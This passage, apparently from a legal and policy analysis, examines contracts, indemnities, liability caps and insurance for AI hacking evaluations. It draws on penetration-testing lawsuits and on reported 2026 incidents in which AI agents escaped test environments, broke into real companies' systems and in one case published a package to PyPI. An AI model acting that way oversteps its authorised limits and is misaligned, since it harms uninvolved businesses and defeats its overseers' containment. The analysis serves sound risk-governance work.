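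A week after the arrests, Coalfire (2019) acknowledged that it and the court administration had interpreted the scope of the job differently. The timing was also open to dispute, because Coalfire's general terms limit testing to weekdays between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain Time unless the order says otherwise, and the testers entered the courthouse in the middle of the night. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding in 2026.

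Because the county settled, no court decided whether the state could authorise a break-in at a county building. The case shows that one public body may not accept a letter from another if it believes it is in charge. Some testers now ask for more protection. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Penetration Testing Clause in Contracts* makes the client responsible for warning the police and requires it to indemnify the tester for the costs of any police response. This clause would have helped pay the legal bills in the county case but would not have prevented the night in jail.

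### The suits against Trustwave

The best-known suits against security firms concern missed intruders rather than tests that exceeded their agreed scope, but they still show how well the contract terms hold up in court. In October 2013, the casino owner Affinity Gaming learned that thieves had stolen its customers' card details. It chose Trustwave from its insurer's short list of acceptable investigators. Trustwave finished work in January 2014, but in April the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that Affinity's systems were still infected.

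Affinity sued Trustwave for breach of contract, fraud and gross negligence. According to BreachExchange, a mailing list about data breaches, Affinity wanted to recover the cost of a second investigation, its legal expenses and payments to banks for replacing cards. In September 2016, a federal judge in Nevada let the contract and fraud claims proceed and dismissed the gross negligence claim, but allowed Affinity to rewrite it, as Trader reported in *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (2016). There seems to be no public ruling on who was right.

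A fraud claim is valuable to a client because a liability cap generally doesn't limit it. Affinity claimed that Trustwave had lied about its abilities and the work it had done. An AI evaluator could face a similar accusation if it assured a developer that its test environment was sealed while knowing that nobody had checked.

Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, suffered one of the largest card thefts of its time in 2008. Its insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid it a total of $30 million and sued Trustwave in Illinois in 2018 to recover it. They argued that Trustwave had certified Heartland as compliant with the card industry's security standard but missed the weakness the thieves used and the malware they installed. Trustwave denied responsibility and sued the insurers in Delaware. No public judgment appears to have ordered Trustwave to repay the $30 million.

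An insurer that pays its customer's loss can usually take over the customer's claim against whoever caused it, a right called subrogation. Any weakness in the customer's claim also weakens the insurer's. JD Supra describes a suit that another insurer, National Union, brought over Trustwave's work for the payments company Euronet. In May 2016, a Delaware judge dismissed the claims based on implied promises about the quality of the work, because Euronet's contracts had validly disclaimed such promises.

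A stranger's insurer would be in a much stronger position. If the furniture retailer's insurer paid for the clean-up and then sued the tester, it would be pursuing the retailer's claim, and the retailer had never accepted a cap or a disclaimer. Insurers also have more money and patience for litigation than most small businesses, so a victim's insurer may pose a greater legal risk to testers than the victim does.

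### Delta and the cost of skipping a check

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). If a court enforces the contract's cap on liability, Delta will recover at most 2% of the loss it claims.

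Delta's best way to avoid the cap is to prove gross negligence. It argues that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed the claim to proceed. Stempel reported that the judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error.

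News reports differed on who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised that much of the suit had survived, whereas Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed the claims the judge dismissed, such as product liability and deceptive business practices. Delta kept the claim it needed most, but the ruling doesn't mean that Delta is likely to win, because Georgia judges can dismiss a suit at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed.

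Whether gross negligence would lift the cap is still in dispute. Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, but according to 2LT, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find Delta's case weak or limit damages to a few million dollars. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts leave a customer like Delta with only "a nominal victory in court".

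Delta's argument would easily apply to an escaped AI test. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet takes little more effort than trying an update on one computer. A developer that wanted to recover more than its evaluator's liability cap would probably argue that skipping this check was gross negligence. The evaluator could answer that the developer had also failed to check.

Delta's passengers were not parties to the contract, so CrowdStrike could not use the cap against them. Some sued, but a federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law on airline services barred it.

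### How often do testers damage strangers' systems?

Nobody appears to publish figures on accidents in which penetration testers damage a third party's systems. Testers have no general duty to report these accidents, and their contracts keep most of what happens during a test confidential. The third party may never learn that the intruder was a tester, and if it does, the testing firm has good reason to settle quietly. No third party appears to have won damages from a penetration tester in a reported judgment.

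Lawyers write clauses about wrong addresses because these accidents can happen. The accidents are probably rare, because a human tester works from a list of permitted addresses and is likely to stop on seeing an unfamiliar company's name. In the 2026 incidents, the AI agents often did not stop.

Irregular estimates that fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations reach a real system, which is more information than the penetration testing industry provides. The estimate can't be used to compare the danger of AI evaluators with that of human testers, because a simulation is much smaller than a penetration test, which may last two weeks. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator running 5,000 simulations per model would reach a real system, on average, about once for every two models it tested, and a penetration testing firm with that record would probably struggle to find clients.

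## How should the contract between developer and evaluator divide the risk?

The developer should probably bear most of the risk of a hacking test, because it supplies the model, decides which safeguards to remove and can usually afford to pay. But the evaluator should bear a serious share when its mistake lets the model escape the test network, or it will have less reason to check that network. No developer or evaluator appears to have published a contract that settles how to divide this risk, and the standard terms for penetration tests fit AI evaluation badly.

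### Why penetration testing terms don't fit

In a penetration test, the client supplies the target and the tester supplies the attacker. In an AI hacking test, the evaluator usually builds the target, and the client supplies the attacking model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

Penetration testing firms make their clients pay for many third-party claims, largely because the client chose what to attack. A developer that signed the same clause would be taking responsibility for a target the evaluator had invented. Irregular's engineers, for example, picked the company name that turned out to belong to a real business. The standard terms also don't cover a client that supplies a dangerous attacker, such as an AI model, because penetration testers bring their own staff and tools.

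The contract should require the developer to disclose any earlier cases of the model, or a closely related one, going out of scope. Models vary widely in how often they do this, and Mythos 5 did so in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. The developer has watched the model throughout its training. Unlike a testing firm, which knows its staff, an evaluator may first encounter an unreleased model when the test begins. A developer that had seen such behaviour and kept quiet would expose the evaluator to a danger the evaluator could not easily discover.

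Permission also works differently in AI tests. A penetration tester who attacks the wrong address can at least show that the client confirmed it. In an AI test the target is meant to be fictional, so no owner of a real system signs anything, and every computer outside the test environment is off limits. The contract can define where the environment ends and who must keep the agent inside it, but it can't authorise an attack on any computer outside.

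An evaluator may also use one environment for several competing developers. Models from a few of Irregular's customers attacked the company with the shared name. If an evaluator promised three developers an indemnity of up to $2 million each, one badly chosen name could cost it $6 million. An evaluator that finds a flaw during one customer's test needs to warn the others without revealing whose model exposed it. The contracts should permit that warning in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it while agents are still running.

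The contract should also account for tight deadlines. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and running 5,000 in 72 hours means finishing more than one a minute. NCC Group, by comparison, asks for three weeks' notice before it tests a client's systems on certain shared servers. The developer chooses its own release date, so it is partly responsible for the hurry. A sensible contract would let the evaluator delay a test to check the environment without paying a penalty. Without that right, an evaluator that found a problem on the first evening would have to either miss its customer's deadline or risk damaging a stranger's systems. A court would probably still expect it to refuse to run the test.

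The evaluator may also be far poorer than its client. METR, one of the better-funded nonprofits, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A $3 million judgment would take about 4% of that money, which donors gave for research. A smaller group might have to close, and its promise to indemnify a developer would be worth little.

### What the companies have published

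The terms that developers and evaluators have made public mostly concern access and publication. Transluce's list of terms for its pilot at OpenAI is unusually full, but it has none on indemnities, liability caps or insurance. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

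The other accounts of the OpenAI pilots are similar. OpenAI's outline of its protocols has headings for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for liability. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

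These pilots have no published liability terms, which is understandable because the assessors will spend most of their time inspecting OpenAI's work on OpenAI's equipment. Commercial contracts for hacking tests matter more, such as the one between Irregular and Anthropic, which neither company has published. It probably caps liability, as most contracts for technology services do, but an outsider can't tell how high any cap is or whether either company promised to pay for the break-ins.

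A common type of cap limits liability to the fees for the previous 12 months. In the pilots, that would cap Transluce's liability at zero, because it takes no payment from OpenAI, which only covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Zero might be the right cap for an unpaid inspector, but the parties should choose it deliberately instead of copying it from a security firm's template.

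Confidentiality terms can also delay a warning to the victim. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable for a weakness in a model, which a criminal could exploit. But if a test breaks into a furniture retailer's systems, the retailer needs to change its passwords that day, so the contract should let the evaluator warn the retailer immediately, whatever the evaluator has agreed about publication.

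### Three views of who should pay

An argument for making the evaluator pay for the damage is that it sells containment as part of its service. It builds the environment, often controls the network and can test the connection before any agent starts. A developer that hires a specialist may reasonably expect it to contain the test properly. If evaluators don't have to pay for their mistakes, careful ones will also find it harder to compete with cheaper, careless ones.

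But if evaluators had to bear every loss, many small firms and nonprofits might stop running hacking tests. Developers would then have to rely on their own staff and a few large contractors for these tests, and the public would get fewer independent opinions. The developer would also have little financial reason to tell the evaluator about a model's unsafe tendencies or to leave some of its safeguards on.

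Making the developer pay for the damage avoids both problems. The developer creates the hazard, earns money from the finished model and can absorb a loss that would ruin its evaluator. It can also pass the cost on to its customers, who benefit from a tested model. But the developer often can't see the evaluator's network. If it has to pay for everything that goes wrong there, it will want to supervise the evaluator closely, which could make the evaluator less independent. An evaluator that never pays for damage might also take less care.

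A third approach is to make each company pay for what it controls. The best-known argument for something like this is in the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which held that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do so is to place each loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that party will then take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent. Fault matters less on this view than in a negligence case, because a party could be the cheapest avoider without having done anything wrong.

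When it is unclear who could prevent an accident most cheaply, Calabresi suggested assigning the loss to the party that could most easily pay someone else to prevent it. In AI evaluation that is usually the developer, because it already has a contract with the evaluator and can buy more containment through it. The evaluator could in theory pay the developer to keep some safeguards on, but a firm with 45 employees is unlikely to persuade the developer to agree.

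Applied to hacking tests, the idea would lead to roughly this division.

| What went wrong | Who should pay the outsider's claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator agreed to seal its environment but left it open | Evaluator, up to a cap | It can test its own connection |
| The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Evaluator, up to a cap | It chose the name and can search for it |
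| The developer knew the model tended to leave tests and didn't warn the evaluator | Developer | A warning costs almost nothing |
| The developer gave the model a false description of a correctly documented environment | Developer | It wrote the prompt |
| Both companies chose an open connection for realism | Developer | It uses the results and could have refused the risk |
| The model broke through containment that both companies had properly checked | Developer | It knows the model best and decided to test it without safeguards |

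The last row will probably matter more as models improve. If a model escapes through a flaw nobody knew about, the evaluator may have had no affordable way to stop it. The developer could at least choose when to run the test and how many safeguards to remove.

Real incidents often combine several rows. In the Irregular case, the connection was open, the company name was real and the prompt was wrong about internet access. The facts can also be hard to establish afterwards. BTW Media, a trade publication, writes that Anthropic set the targets for the exercises, whereas Irregular writes that its engineering team chose the company name. Both could be true if Anthropic wrote the objective and Irregular supplied the name, but a legal dispute over this could take months.

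A short document for each test would prevent much of this. It could record whether the internet connection is open, who checked it, which safeguards the developer removed and who will watch the logs. Irregular already plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers. If the contract referred to the same document when dividing responsibility for outsiders' claims, the engineers would have a good reason to fill it in carefully.

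Although the victim is sometimes the cheapest avoider, Irregular was better placed to prevent this damage because it had to check only one environment. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into had weak security, and fixing it might have cost less than watching an agent for a day. But the company had no way to know that a test was coming, so relying on victims to protect themselves from escaped tests would have required every poorly protected business on the internet to improve its security.

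### A $3 million judgment

Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $400,000 for a hacking test, and the model escapes and destroys a hospital supplier's order records. The supplier wins a $3 million judgment against both companies. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the evaluator and 40% to the developer, and local law lets the supplier collect the full amount from either. Assume for now that both companies can pay.

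If the contract has no terms on outsiders' claims, each company ends up paying in proportion to its fault, which is $1.8 million for the evaluator and $1.2 million for the developer. If the supplier collects more than its share from either company, that company can recover the excess from the other.

Now suppose the evaluator has promised to indemnify the developer for the whole of any outsider's claim, but the contract caps the evaluator's liability at its fee. The supplier collects $3 million from the developer, which can recover only $400,000 from the evaluator and so bears $2.6 million. The developer is $1.4 million worse off than it would be under a contract with neither term, even though the indemnity sounds very favourable to it, because the cap also limits its right to recover the evaluator's share of the fault.

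With the same indemnity and a $2 million cap, the evaluator bears $2 million and the developer $1 million. If the developer instead indemnifies the evaluator in full, the developer bears all $3 million.

These figures assume that the supplier collects from the developer. It might instead collect from the evaluator, perhaps because the evaluator has a local bank account or a large insurance policy. The cap limits only what the developer can recover, so the evaluator would owe the supplier the full $3 million. It could then ask the developer for $1.2 million, the developer's share of the loss based on fault. But the evaluator has promised to protect the developer from outsiders' claims up to the cap. With a $400,000 cap, the evaluator gets back only $800,000 and bears $2.2 million. With a $2 million cap, the promise covers the developer's entire share, so the evaluator gets nothing back.

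| Contract terms | Final cost if the supplier collects from the developer (evaluator / developer) | Final cost if the supplier collects from the evaluator (evaluator / developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on outsiders' claims | $1.8m / $1.2m | $1.8m / $1.2m |
| Full evaluator indemnity, capped at the $400,000 fee | $0.4m / $2.6m | $2.2m / $0.8m |
| Full evaluator indemnity, capped at $2 million | $2m / $1m | $3m / $0 |
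| Full developer indemnity, no cap | $0 / $3m | $0 / $3m |

An evaluator that signs the contract with the $2 million cap could still lose the whole $3 million, depending on which company the supplier's lawyers choose to pursue. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a second promise, under which the developer reimburses it for anything above the cap that it pays to outsiders. The evaluator's cost would then be $400,000 or $2 million, regardless of which company the supplier pursued.

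The wording also needs care because each full indemnity in the table makes one company pay for the other's carelessness, and many American courts enforce such a promise only if the contract states it clearly. A clause that promises to cover "all claims" might not be enough. A court might also refuse to apply the cap if the evaluator was grossly negligent, in which case the developer could try to recover the full $3 million under the capped indemnities.

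### How the terms affect the evaluator's care

How the contract divides the $3 million matters less to the supplier than it does for the precautions taken before the next test. Suppose, using invented rates, that one engagement in 50 would end in a judgment like this, and that a $10,000 independent check of the network would cut the risk to one in 200. The check would reduce the expected loss by 1.5% of $3 million, or $45,000, so it is clearly worth doing.

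The evaluator might not agree. If the supplier would collect from the developer, the check saves the evaluator an average of $27,000 when the contract has no terms on outsiders' claims and $30,000 with the $2 million cap, so it would pay for the check in both cases. If the cap equals the evaluator's fee, the check saves it only $6,000, and with a full developer indemnity it saves nothing. An evaluator that considered only these savings would skip the check in the last two cases.

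Evaluators also care about their reputation and the people they might harm. And the developer would save $39,000 or $45,000 in those two cases, so it has good reason to pay for the check. It can add $10,000 to the fee and ask to see the results. This is the strongest reply to the worry that a developer indemnity makes evaluators careless. But the developer has to know which checks to ask for and verify that the evaluator did them. Anthropic could have asked Irregular to demonstrate that each environment was sealed, but apparently did not.

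A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to pay the first part of any claim caused by its own failure, and for the developer to pay the rest. The evaluator's share should be large enough that it would rather check the network than risk a claim, but small enough that it can pay. For a firm with $80 million from investors, that might be $2 million. For a nonprofit with a few staff, it might be $100,000, and the developer would have to do more of the checking. The fee would be a poor basis for setting the evaluator's share, as it is in penetration testing.

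Courts would normally let a developer refuse to indemnify an evaluator whose staff knowingly allowed an agent to keep operating inside a real system. The contract should also deny indemnity to a developer that hid an earlier escape.

### Does an indemnity make an evaluator less independent?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has taken the view since at least 1982 that an indemnity can compromise an auditor. Companies that sell shares to the public must have independent accountants audit their financial statements. An accountant who might have to pay for missing a fraud has a reason to look for it. In the SEC's reasoning, quoted by the law firm Norris McLaughlin, a client who protects an accountant from the consequences of the accountant's own negligence weakens or removes "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration".

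SEC staff confirm in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) that an accountant with such an indemnity is not independent. They also object to a promise to cover an auditor's losses when the client's managers knowingly lied to the auditor. This guidance is the staff's view, not a formal rule. An article on JD Supra argues that the staff stretched the original principle, because the second promise need not protect an auditor from its own negligence.

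The SEC has gone to court to enforce this principle. *Auditor Independence* (2024), on TheCorporateCounsel.net, describes the SEC's case against the audit firm Prager Metis. According to the SEC, the firm included indemnities in its engagement letters for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations between 2017 and 2020. The case ended in a settlement with civil penalties and permanent injunctions.

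These rules don't apply to AI evaluators, and the reasoning behind them applies only in part. A financial auditor can be careless mainly in its report, but an AI evaluator can also be careless in running a test, and a contract can treat the two separately. If the developer promises to pay only for break-ins, the evaluator still risks a claim if it negligently tells the developer that a dangerous model is safe. The promise may make the evaluator less careful about its firewall, but it doesn't encourage a more favorable report.

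That changes once a break-in has happened. Suppose the evaluator has paid the hospital supplier $3 million and is waiting for the developer to reimburse it. The developer says the evaluator was grossly negligent and refuses to pay until a court rules. Meanwhile, the evaluator is due to publish its findings on the developer's next model, and it may hesitate to publish a harsh report while it is owed the money. The SEC's staff see a similar danger in unpaid audit fees, because an auditor owed a large sum for a long time may appear to have a direct interest in its client's results.

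An evaluator that owes the developer money has the same difficulty, since the developer could quietly offer to drop its claim. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants no longer considers an auditor independent if the auditor has promised to indemnify its client for losses arising from the client's own acts. A full indemnity from the evaluator would be very similar in the $3 million case, because the evaluator would pay for the developer's 40% share of the fault.

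The terms of the indemnity could reduce the pressure. The developer could agree to pay first and take any dispute to an arbitrator afterwards. Indemnities also often let the party that pays control the legal defence. The developer could then decide what the evaluator's lawyers said in public about the developer's model, so the evaluator should insist on its own lawyer. The evaluator should also not be the only party to investigate the incident, because its share of the bill may depend on whether the model or the firewall is found to be at fault.

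### Embedded assessors

Anthropic wants its independent evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that would go bankrupt without Anthropic's indemnity arguably depends on it, but that is a stronger reason to limit what an evaluator with little money has to pay in the first place than to refuse it protection.

When assessors work inside a developer's offices, an indemnity from the developer for break-ins should rarely give them protection they ought not to have. The developer controls the machines and could probably prevent any escape at the lowest cost, so it should usually bear the loss anyway.

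Other ties are more troubling. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic if the staff who deal with the company had to be as independent as auditors. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A bank would not hire an auditor with such ties, but there may not yet be enough qualified AI evaluators for developers to be so strict.

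An assessor should be warier of a promise to protect it from claims over its own careless conclusions. The SEC objects to this kind of indemnity, which would remove a reason for the assessor to investigate more thoroughly. By contrast, a developer's promise not to sue over an honest but unwelcome report makes it safer for the assessor to criticize, and the developer gives up only claims it shouldn't bring.

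### The audits Illinois will require

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the United States requires outside audits, although they are also under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act".

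The act's audit provisions don't mention indemnities. A developer could argue that "financial interest" means something like shares or a loan, not a promise to pay possible future claims. An opponent would point out that the act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use this phrase for their own professional standards, which require independence. If a court read it that way, an indemnity for the auditor's own negligence might be unlawful. Illinois could settle the question more simply by adding a sentence about indemnities to the act before 2028.

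The auditor is unlikely to break into anyone's systems, because it checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework, and the developer may require it to read documents on the premises. Third parties would also struggle to sue over a careless audit. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), for example, the California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. The auditor's main financial risk would therefore be a claim by the developer, so a low liability cap could weaken its incentive to be careful by about as much as an indemnity would. US banking regulators warned banks in 2006 not to sign audit agreements that limit the auditor's liability in this way.

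A firm that both tests and audits for a developer is the harder case. The Illinois act requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which could include hacking tests. If Irregular ran those tests and then audited the framework, it would be judging its own work. The SEC's staff don't accept this from accountants, who can't keep a client's books and then audit them. The act seems to allow it, but the auditor must describe its procedures for managing conflicts and disclose the conflicts of the people involved. An unpaid indemnity claim of $3 million should count as a conflict.

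### What would a safe harbour cover?

A safe harbour protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions. Most proposed safe harbours for evaluators concern their relationship with developers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found companies' policies on independent evaluation "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers who tested a model in good faith risked breaking the company's rules and losing their accounts. Klyman, Longpre and their colleagues want developers to commit to protecting such work from lawsuits and account bans.

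Others have made similar requests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted more legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour for research on generative AI platforms.

These ideas would help a university researcher who probes a public chatbot without asking. A hired evaluator needs them less, because it already has the developer's permission. They wouldn't protect either one from a claim by the hospital supplier, because the developer can't waive the supplier's claim.

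*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, notes that a safe harbour could protect either an AI company or an independent researcher. Several recent bills would protect the company. California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary panels to test and certify AI models, and given legal protection to companies that took part. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), it didn't fully advance that year, and the nonprofit Fathom planned to bring back a revised version in California and other states. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act*, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give developers conditional immunity for certain errors by their AI products. It was aimed at products that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for their clients, so it would be a poor fit for an agent that escaped from a test.

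If a future law shielded developers but not evaluators from liability for an escaped test, the supplier it harmed could no longer collect from the developer and would have to rely on the evaluator, which usually has less money. The evaluator could also lose its right to recover money from the developer for the developer's 40% share of the fault.

A legislature could instead protect evaluators from outsiders' claims, on the grounds that their tests benefit the public and that a single judgment could close a useful nonprofit. But if the law simply abolished those claims, the supplier would have to pay for its own lost records, even though it was the only party with no say in the test and no chance to negotiate its terms.

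A better statute would limit the evaluator's liability to a fixed sum and make the developer liable for the rest, even when only the evaluator was careless. A well-drafted indemnity has the same effect, but under the statute the supplier's protection wouldn't depend on how well the two companies had drafted their contract. Developers would object to paying for mistakes on networks they don't run, but they choose their evaluators and can withhold a model until they have seen proof that the environment is sealed. The limit should apply only if the evaluator promptly warns the organisations its tests have damaged, since the supplier can't claim against a developer for a break-in it doesn't know about.

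## Whose insurance would pay?

If a test escapes and damages an outside party's systems, the evaluator's technology errors and omissions policy is the most likely to pay the claim, because it covers mistakes in the evaluator's work for customers. Cyber policies pay mainly when someone attacks the policyholder, and general liability policies mostly exclude damage to data. Even a technology policy may not pay the full claim, since legal fees can use up its limit and it is unclear how several exclusions apply to hacking tests. In 2026, insurers also gained new standard wording for excluding AI.

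### Three policies and one claim

Suppose the furniture retailer demands $900,000 from the evaluator whose engineer left the firewall open. The evaluator probably has general liability insurance, as most businesses do, and either separate technology and cyber policies or one that combines them.

General liability insurance covers accidental injury and property damage. An insurer might argue that a deliberate attack by a model is not an accident, but the evaluator would have a good answer in *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018). In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a building firm's careless supervision of an employee could be an accident even though the employee had deliberately abused a student.

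The retailer's main problem is that it lost data. The standard American policy doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, and it excludes damages for losing, corrupting or being unable to access data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015). A separate form restores some of that cover for businesses that buy it. Carlton Fields' *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion* describes a 2014 endorsement that also excludes claims over access to confidential information, such as stolen customer lists.

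Cyber insurance usually covers liability only if there was a breach of the policyholder's own systems or of data in its care. The combined technology and cyber policy from Corvus, an American cyber insurer, defines a security breach to include the use of the insured's computers by an "authorized person in an unauthorized manner". The evaluator could argue that this describes an agent that had permission to attack practice machines and attacked a retailer instead, but the insurer would reply that an agent isn't a person.

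The same definition covers malicious code sent from the insured's computers, so a claim over a package like the one Mythos 5 published on PyPI would fit it better than a claim over a direct break-in, even if the same evaluator's mistake caused both. In *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, Hinton (2026) returns to a question Erin Kenneally asked a year earlier, whether network security cover would pay when the policyholder's own agent breaks in. The Corvus wording is unclear on this point.

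The technology errors and omissions part of the Corvus policy fits the retailer's claim much better than a general liability policy, under which the claim fails because data isn't tangible property. It covers errors and neglect in technology services, including computer security consulting, and in other professional services. The claimant doesn't have to be the insured's customer. The policy excludes damage to tangible property, but data doesn't count as tangible property here either, so the exclusion doesn't apply to the retailer's claim.

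| Policy | What triggers the liability cover | Would it cover the retailer's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury or damage to tangible property | Mostly not, because the loss is data |
| Cyber | A breach of the policyholder's systems or data, and often malicious code sent from its systems | Doubtful for a direct break-in |
| Technology errors and omissions | A mistake in services for customers | Probably, unless an exclusion applies |

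### When the claim arrives

A general liability policy usually covers damage that happens during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later. Technology policies normally work on a claims-made basis, which means the claim itself must arrive during the policy period. Many also require the policyholder to report the claim within that period or a short extension.

This can leave a gap. Suppose the evaluator's policies follow the calendar year. The agent breaks into the retailer's system in April 2026, the evaluator's chief technology officer finds out in July, and the retailer's demand arrives in February 2027. The 2026 policy doesn't cover the demand because it arrived after the policy ended. The 2027 policy probably excludes it because a senior officer already knew that a claim might follow. Corvus has an exclusion like this, and so does Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance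 Coverage Part* (2023), a policy for start-ups. Both exclusions apply only if someone on a short list of senior people knew, so an engineer's unreported suspicion wouldn't trigger them.

The evaluator can avoid the gap by reporting the break-in to its 2026 insurer before anyone complains. Policies that accept such a report usually treat a later claim as if it had arrived on the day of the report. The evaluator can lose coverage if it misses the reporting deadline. Courts often forgive late notice if the delay didn't harm the insurer, but in *Pacific Employers v. Superior Court* (1990) a California appeals court refused to do so for a policy that required reporting within the policy period.

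The policyholder also pays the first part of each claim, which insurers call a retention or deductible. Legal fees usually come out of the same limit as the damages. Philadelphia Consolidated's *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Coverage Form* (2023) warns that claim expenses may use up the entire limit, and an application form from the insurer At-Bay (June 2026) contains similar terms.

Suppose the evaluator has a $1 million limit and a $50,000 retention. It spends $400,000 fighting the retailer's claim in court, loses, and owes the retailer $900,000. The evaluator pays the first $50,000 of the legal bill, and the insurer pays the other $350,000 out of the limit. That leaves $650,000 of insurance for the retailer, which must collect the remaining $250,000 from the evaluator. If the evaluator had settled for $900,000 at the start, the insurer would have paid all but the $50,000 retention.

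The evaluator also pays some costs itself. Corvus doesn't count legal costs from before a claim, or the salaries of the insured's staff, as defence expenses. An evaluator whose staff spend a month searching old transcripts for other break-ins may have to pay for that work.

### Is a test a professional service?

An evaluator that charges for its tests should satisfy most definitions of a professional service. Unpaid evaluators have to check the policy's wording more closely. Corvus covers technology services performed for others "for a fee or other compensation" and professional services performed for a fee "or other consideration". Transluce, an unpaid assessor, could argue that the computing costs OpenAI covers, or its access to the models, are consideration. An insurer could answer that these are only the resources Transluce needs to do the work.

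Embroker's definition is harder to apply. It covers services connected with the policyholder's "technology product", which includes software sold for compensation but also "technology consulting services", with no mention of payment. A nonprofit evaluator with this policy could rely on the consulting entry, but would do better to have the insurer add a sentence naming AI evaluation, paid or unpaid, as an insured service.

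A developer that tests its own model has the weakest argument for coverage. OpenAI had no customer for the test that reached Hugging Face, so under wording like Corvus' it would have trouble showing that it was performing a service for others. It might argue that the test helped prepare a product for sale, but the model may never be sold, at least not with its safeguards removed. The same break-in could therefore be covered by an outside evaluator's policy but not by the developer's.

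### Deliberate acts when the job is hacking

Embroker excludes claims arising from "deliberate, dishonest, fraudulent or criminal acts", and Corvus has a similar exclusion. California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful acts, but lets them cover negligence.

An insurer could refuse to pay because the evaluator deliberately launched a hacking agent. The evaluator would answer that it meant to attack an invented company and was merely careless about the firewall. The evaluator would probably win, because courts read exclusions narrowly and usually resolve ambiguities against the insurer that wrote them. The insurer's reading would also leave a firm that tests security for a living with almost no coverage.

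The model's own intentions shouldn't trigger the exclusion either. Corvus's list of insureds includes employees and individual contractors but not software, so Claude Opus 4.7 was not an insured whose acts could take away the evaluator's cover, however deliberate its attack looked.

The harder case is a staff member who sees that an agent has escaped and lets it continue. Under the Corvus policy, the company loses its cover only if one of its senior officers took part or knew. An engineer who kept quiet would personally lose cover, but the company could still claim. In a small evaluator, though, the person reading the logs may well be the chief technology officer, in which case the company would lose its cover too.

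The insurer pays for a defence at first despite either exclusion. The policyholder has to repay the legal costs only after a final ruling that it acted deliberately. Most civil cases settle, so that ruling may never come. An evaluator accused of acting deliberately therefore has a strong reason to settle, and to have the insurer fund the settlement if possible.

A less obvious exclusion in the Corvus technology cover applies to claims over the "unauthorized or surreptitious collection of any information by an Insured". The clause seems aimed at companies that track people without consent. But an agent that downloads a retailer's customer records has also collected information without authority, and the insurer could argue that the evaluator, as the insured, collected it through the agent. An evaluator should ask its insurer to delete the clause or limit it to deliberate collection.

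### Indemnities and fines

An evaluator that signs a broad indemnity may agree to pay for more than its insurance policy covers. In the hospital supplier's case, an evaluator that had agreed to pay the developer's $1.2 million share would owe that sum only because it signed the indemnity.

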